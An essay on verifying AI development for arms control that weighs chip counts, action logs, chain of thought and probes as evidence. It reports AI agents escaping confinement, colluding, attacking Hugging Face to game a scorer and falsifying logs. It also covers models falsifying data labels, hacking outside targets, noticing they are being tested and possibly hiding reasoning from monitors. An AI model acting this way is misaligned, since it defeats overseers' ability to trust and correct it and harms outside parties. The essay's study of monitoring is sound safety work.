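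The best reply to Daley is that the parties can limit what comes out of the system. An enclosure that releases only one pass or fail every three months gives away at most 40 bits in ten years, however clever the analyst or advanced the future program. Daley accepts the principle and makes "filterability" one of his main demands, meaning that the host should be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and passed on. But he says that existing research has measured and reduced leaks only in six limited tasks, not in a whole system facing a hostile state.

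The pass-or-fail reply works best as long as every answer is a pass. After a fail, the inspector will want to know why, and each explanation discloses more. Evidence from cameras and interviews can't be reduced to single bits. Results that come every three months may also be too late, because a host with 100,000 chips can finish a threshold run in 29 days and may have copied the model before the next result arrives. Weekly results would still leak very little, at most 520 bits in ten years, but the enclosure would have to complete its checks within days.

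Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to start testing such systems before governments take fixed positions, as the seismologists in Geneva did. Their work took two decades, and he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. Trials could begin separately in each country, and they would show how much a given system leaks and how much it detects, which both sides of this argument are mostly guessing at now.

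### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments have not come close to such an agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), their first talks dedicated to AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". In November 2024 the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

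Interest revived in May 2026, after a powerful new Anthropic model called Mythos alarmed both capitals. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for a line to report incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence, would meet by November. China's foreign ministry gave a similar account of regular talks on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, as summarised in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

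On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two sides also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place.

An incident channel depends on each state's willingness to report its own accidents, so it provides declarations without verification. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Those domestic requirements could lay some groundwork for declaring training runs, which would need much the same arrangements. But the experts VOA interviewed did not expect the talks to produce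 comprehensive rules.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult because an inspector would have to know how a commander reached a decision. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

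The dispute over chips may also make it harder to count them in future. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's remark that China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it tries to develop its own. American officials can check Nvidia's sales records without China's help, but inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips made there.

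## Reading what an AI system reports about itself

Chip counts show how much computing a country could do, and training logs show how a developer used it, but neither shows how the finished model behaves. Most evidence about behaviour comes from observing the model at work. Many models now run as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They leave a lot of text, much of it written by the model.

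### Four kinds of report

The software that runs an agent keeps an action log, which lists the commands the model issued and their results. The log may show that an agent opened a file, but not why. The reason may appear in the chain of thought, the text the model writes before it answers or acts. People can ask the model afterwards what it did, and the developer can record the model's internal activity, the huge quantity of numbers that pass between its layers as it works.

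| | Developer | Outside evaluator | Another state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Can read it | Sees what the developer supplies | Sees only traces on its own computers | An agent may have altered it, or acted where nothing kept a record |
| Chain of thought | Can read it while it is in ordinary language | Sees it for some models | Usually can't see it | It may leave out what caused the answer |
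| Answers about itself | Can ask | Can ask | Can ask if it can use the model | They may be false |
| Internal activity | Can record it but interpret little of it | Rarely has access | Has access only if the weights are public | Nobody can reliably interpret most of it |

A developer can let an evaluator read one model's chain of thought but not another's. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought on two of those days. It could not read the chain of thought of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on one important measure.

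### Withheld reasoning and reasoning without words

A company that withholds a model's chain of thought for commercial reasons resembles a state that encrypts its telemetry, because a readable text exists and the company could hand it over. But a model might also reason in a form that not even its developer can read.

The essay *What is neuralese?* explains how this could happen. A model produces each small piece of text in one pass through its layers, and a single pass allows only limited reasoning. To solve a hard problem, the model writes down intermediate thoughts and reads them back in later passes. A different design could replace the words it reads back with a long list of numbers, which researchers call neuralese.

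A list of numbers can carry far more information than a word piece. A word piece chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, while a list of 10,000 16-bit numbers could carry 160,000 bits. According to the essay, nobody has really demonstrated the expected gain in ability.

A rule against secrecy would not solve this problem, because the developer would have no readable version to disclose. START I could require interpretive data because engineers had designed the format of the missile's telemetry, whereas the format of a model's internal numbers emerges from training.

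The question became urgent in early September 2026, when the press reported that Astra passes some of its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly but still needs written reasoning for difficult work. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that safety experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until no readable reasoning was left. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the reports by writing that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

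Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, responded by urging Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides of the argument had co-written a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), fourteen months earlier. It warned that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

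The neuralese essay summarises OpenAI's other replies, including that Astra performs too few hidden steps to damage monitoring much and that reading chains of thought was never a permanent solution. The essay fairly objects that outsiders have no direct evidence about the number of steps. But an evaluator with access to the design could settle this by confirming an upper limit, without publishing anything else about how Astra works.

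### Does the model need what it writes?

Missile telemetry has to be accurate because the missile's own engineers rely on it. A reasoning model's chain of thought has no comparable guarantee. Developers typically reward the model for its final answer, so its chain of thought has to be true only where the model's later steps depend on it.

Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) uses a distinction from Emmons and colleagues between reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer and reasoning that only justifies the answer. A model may get 17 × 24 = 408 without writing any steps, and any working it adds afterwards only justifies the result. In a problem with forty dependent steps, the model has to write down intermediate results, and a false one usually makes the answer wrong. Emmons and colleagues found that the models of the time reported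 their steps faithfully when they needed the text to solve the problem, but not reliably when they didn't.

Schulz builds a two-part safety argument on this finding. The developer shows first that a model can't do a particular dangerous task without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would notice the reasoning the task requires. Irrelevant or invented passages elsewhere in the text don't weaken the argument.

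The first part is harder to test than it looks. A model that isn't allowed to write a chain of thought could reason in its answer instead, which would make it seem more capable without written reasoning than it is. It could also underperform, perhaps deliberately, which would lead the developer to underestimate the danger.

Astra has also weakened the argument. The model could still do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing out its reasoning. Evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way, measured by how long they take a person, may have grown about tenfold. An engineer needs true telemetry however good the missile is, but a more capable model can do more of its work without writing anything down.

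### Testing the text against known causes

To test whether a chain of thought reveals what caused an answer, an experimenter has to know the cause already, just as a seismologist needs explosions of known yield to calibrate yield estimates. The experimenter can introduce a cause, such as a hint. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 hard questions correctly without hints and 70 with them. The hints must have changed at least 30 answers. If the reasoning mentions the hint in only six of those cases, someone who reads only the reasoning will miss most of the hints' influence.

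OpenAI uses a set of such tests, which Guan and colleagues described in 2025. A second model, the monitor, reads the first model's output and must determine whether the added information influenced the answer. In other tests, it must identify the steps the first model took on a problem with few valid solutions, or predict a measurable result, such as whether a program cheated.

The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. If the score were the product of the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything would score zero because it clears no innocent cases.

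OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reported encouraging results. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt, did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor at the scale then in use. A developer could also gain some transparency by running a smaller model for longer, though this would cost more.

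The system card reports "a substantial decrease" in Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of text, mainly because Astra wrote less and often left out the evidence the monitors needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

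A test that combined health questions with a patient's opinion gives an example of justification after the fact. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a seemingly independent reason for them. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so in this case the answer showed the opinion's influence better than the reasoning did.

OpenAI also measures how well a model can control the form of its reasoning when a user asks, for instance by writing only in lowercase letters. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented failure at this as a good sign. For texts of roughly 1,000 word pieces, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Poor control had been one reason to think that deception in the chain of thought would be difficult,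 although obeying a request about capital letters is not itself deception.

Most of the bad news comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and the company found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline past a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is well behaved. Outsiders would need to know that limit to hold the company to it.

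The system card also presents Astra as better behaved than Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past programming work and had each model continue them with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the comparison depends partly on how many cases the monitor missed. If it caught 90% of Sol's cases, Sol had about 81, and Astra would have had just as many if the monitor caught only 42% of its cases. Such a steep drop in the detection rate seems unlikely, because Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's in the other tests. Even so, a fall in detected violations is less reassuring when detection has also become harder.

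OpenAI has released data and code for many of these tests, though some depend on private data. Repeating the central tests on a commercial model also requires its unedited chain of thought, which the developer controls.

### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another AI model, scores each of the model's attempts. If the grader reads the chain of thought and penalizes a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out of the text and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore tries to keep graders from seeing chains of thought. It says in the Astra system card that it is "fairly confident" there was no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought.

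That phrase is sensibly cautious, because graders had seen chains of thought by accident before. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to search its past training runs. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI found little cause for alarm about the individual incidents but acknowledged that enough such training would be expected to make reasoning harder to monitor.

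OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. It adds that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed chains of thought in 8% of training episodes for three of its models.

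The review also describes how damage could escape OpenAI's tests. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a forbidden goal in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader gave it a lower score only then. That would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 attempts in a million

OpenAI's measurements could easily miss such a small effect, but in a large enough training run it might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. An outsider would need to know how much training the model had received to judge whether the run was large enough, and OpenAI treats that as a commercial secret.

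Redwood's reviewer then judged the account under three levels of trust in OpenAI. It looked very reasonable if OpenAI had good evidence for the claims it hadn't supported, somewhat weaker if the reader disregarded those claims, and "absolutely not convincing" if the reader suspected OpenAI of choosing its facts to reassure people. Arms control inspectors often have to make that last assumption.

A model's reasoning could become hard to monitor even if no grader ever reads it. Developers sometimes train new models on the output of old ones, which could pass on habits that make reasoning hard to monitor. Training on final answers can also change how a model writes its reasoning.

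### Asking the model and looking inside it

Apollo's tests included a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, in which the model had to label data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim or failed to correct one. Apollo could recognise those answers as false because it had a separate record of the labels.

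Asking a model questions can still produce more evidence. In its 2025 study, OpenAI found that monitoring improved when it asked a model follow-up questions and read the chains of thought behind the replies.

Apollo warned against relying on the low rate for Astra. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought included a statement that it might be in a test. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises may not continue outside the test.

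The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the whole environment was simulated, which was true, but the institute could not tell how far that idea influenced the attacks. In earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions.

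An inspector would ideally check a model's statements about itself against its internal activity. One tool for this is an activation probe. Engineers record the model's internal numbers in many labelled cases, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a formula that distinguishes the two groups. Like a formula calibrated in Nevada to estimate a nuclear test's yield from its seismic magnitude, a probe may give wrong results in conditions unlike those it was fitted to.

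A probe also raises many false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of a million runs are bad, and the probe flags 95 of them along with 1% of the good ones. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms are then real. A probe this accurate is good enough for choosing which runs to examine, but not for accusing anyone.

OpenAI uses probes in roughly this way. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes come first, other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can go through the full record. OpenAI replayed the records of a July 2026 attack by its own agents on another company. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their confinement and more than 30 hours before they breached the company's systems. The result is useful, but OpenAI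 built the expanded system after the attack and knew what to look for. The replay also doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that treaty verification has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent. They think attempts to interpret a model's internal parts have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. This overstates the contrast with nuclear measurements a little, since experts argued for years about Soviet test yields. But those experts could eventually check their formulas against explosions of known size. Researchers can check methods for reading a model's intentions only against cases they can set up or have already found out about.

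### METR reads OpenAI's records

The July attack led to an unusually detailed outside examination of a developer's records. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and many then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

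OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited chains of thought, along with the contents of the main message board. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve as intended, so agents looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. It needed the chains of thought to reach this conclusion, because the commands alone would not have shown why agents wanted the data. The chains of thought also showed that agents had recognised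 the attack as outside their task.

#### Were the records complete and genuine?

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board.

To test the larger set, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that its data included a little over 90% of that activity. An auditor compares a buyer's books with a seller's in the same way, but here OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

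In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified the log. All the cases METR found were small and obvious trials. METR looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but acknowledged that a sufficiently good one might leave no trace in a transcript.

In this incident agents tampered with the action log, which would seem to be the most trustworthy of the four reports because ordinary software writes it. They discussed the tampering openly in their chains of thought, which they showed no interest in altering. METR suggests, without claiming to know, that OpenAI's practice of trying not to train on chains of thought may explain this, in which case the practice preserved valuable evidence.

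The message board could have been altered too. OpenAI collected the data on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thought a significant change was unlikely but could not rule it out.

#### Who did the reading?

Three investigators could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators missed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one of them at first failed to make clear that a plainly malicious act was malicious.

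Sol had also taken part in the attack, as the model behind the other 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. A treaty inspector would be unlikely to rely on the host country's interpretation of its own missile telemetry. The investigators had little choice but to use AI to cover so much material in the time they had, though using a different developer's model for part of the work would have provided a check.

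#### What the agreement left out

The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR had earlier called for investigations that cover root causes and proposed remedies, and had accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

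OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained over 100 passages from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word, and they paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers therefore had to trust the investigators, and not only OpenAI, about the reasoning they could not see.

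METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the terms and called for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. Legal powers would make investigators less dependent on an invitation, but would not by themselves solve the problem of reading so much material.

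### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each group "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on the assessment. It says the programme fulfils the voluntary accord that AI firms signed at the White House in September, and does not mention Altman's pledge.

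Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. That is about 500 working days in total, compared with at most 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working against their developer.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

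The first claim requires training records, which METR's summer investigation did not cover. It also bears directly on whether graders saw chains of thought.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it may publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. Letting Apollo report refusals is a good rule, because a company that refuses to confirm harmless facts will attract suspicion for no benefit. But a refusal would not prove much by itself, because it could protect a real trade secret.

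The assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's own safety arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

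Another government would get much less from this arrangement. It could read the public reports, but it would have to trust evaluators whom OpenAI selected and whose access OpenAI controls. An agreement between the United States and China would probably need evaluators acceptable to both, and each country might fear that the other's experts would take home ideas for building better models.

### When the developer can't tell either

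In the nuclear cases, the host usually knew the facts being verified. Soviet engineers knew the throw-weight of the SS-25, and a government that presents a dummy warhead knows it is a dummy. The inspector's task is to learn what the host knows, or to make lying about it too risky.

An AI developer may be honest and still give a false account of its model. Pachocki (2026) titles one section of *An Alien Mind* "Intellect we don't fully understand". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on confinement during training because it can't yet fully rely on its models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as their developers intend.

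Suppose an inspector is 95% sure that a developer is reporting honestly, and thinks the developer's tests would detect a certain hidden tendency 60% of the time. If the tendency exists, the chance that the developer will discover and report it is

0.95 × 0.60 = 57%

Making the developer perfectly honest would raise the chance that it detects and declares the tendency to only 60%. Tests that detect the tendency 90% of the time would raise that chance to about 86%, even if the original doubt about the developer's honesty remained. Penalties for false declarations can make the developer more honest but do little to improve the tests.

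Those under nuclear inspection are sometimes uncertain too. An operator may not know why 6 kg of uranium is missing, and after the bombing Iran may not have known exactly how much of its stock had survived. But a scale gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is in the room, while an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Repeating the test will not average out the resulting error.

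An AI developer and an outside inspector share an interest that the two sides in a missile treaty mostly lacked. The developer does not want its own AI agents to mislead it, so it has reason to invite outsiders who might notice what its staff missed. It may still want to hide what they find from customers, rivals and regulators.

Both also need evidence that neither the model nor the developer produced. In the July attack, some of it came from the victim, Hugging Face, which reported that it had cut off the agents on 13 July. METR reached the same conclusion from OpenAI's transcripts.
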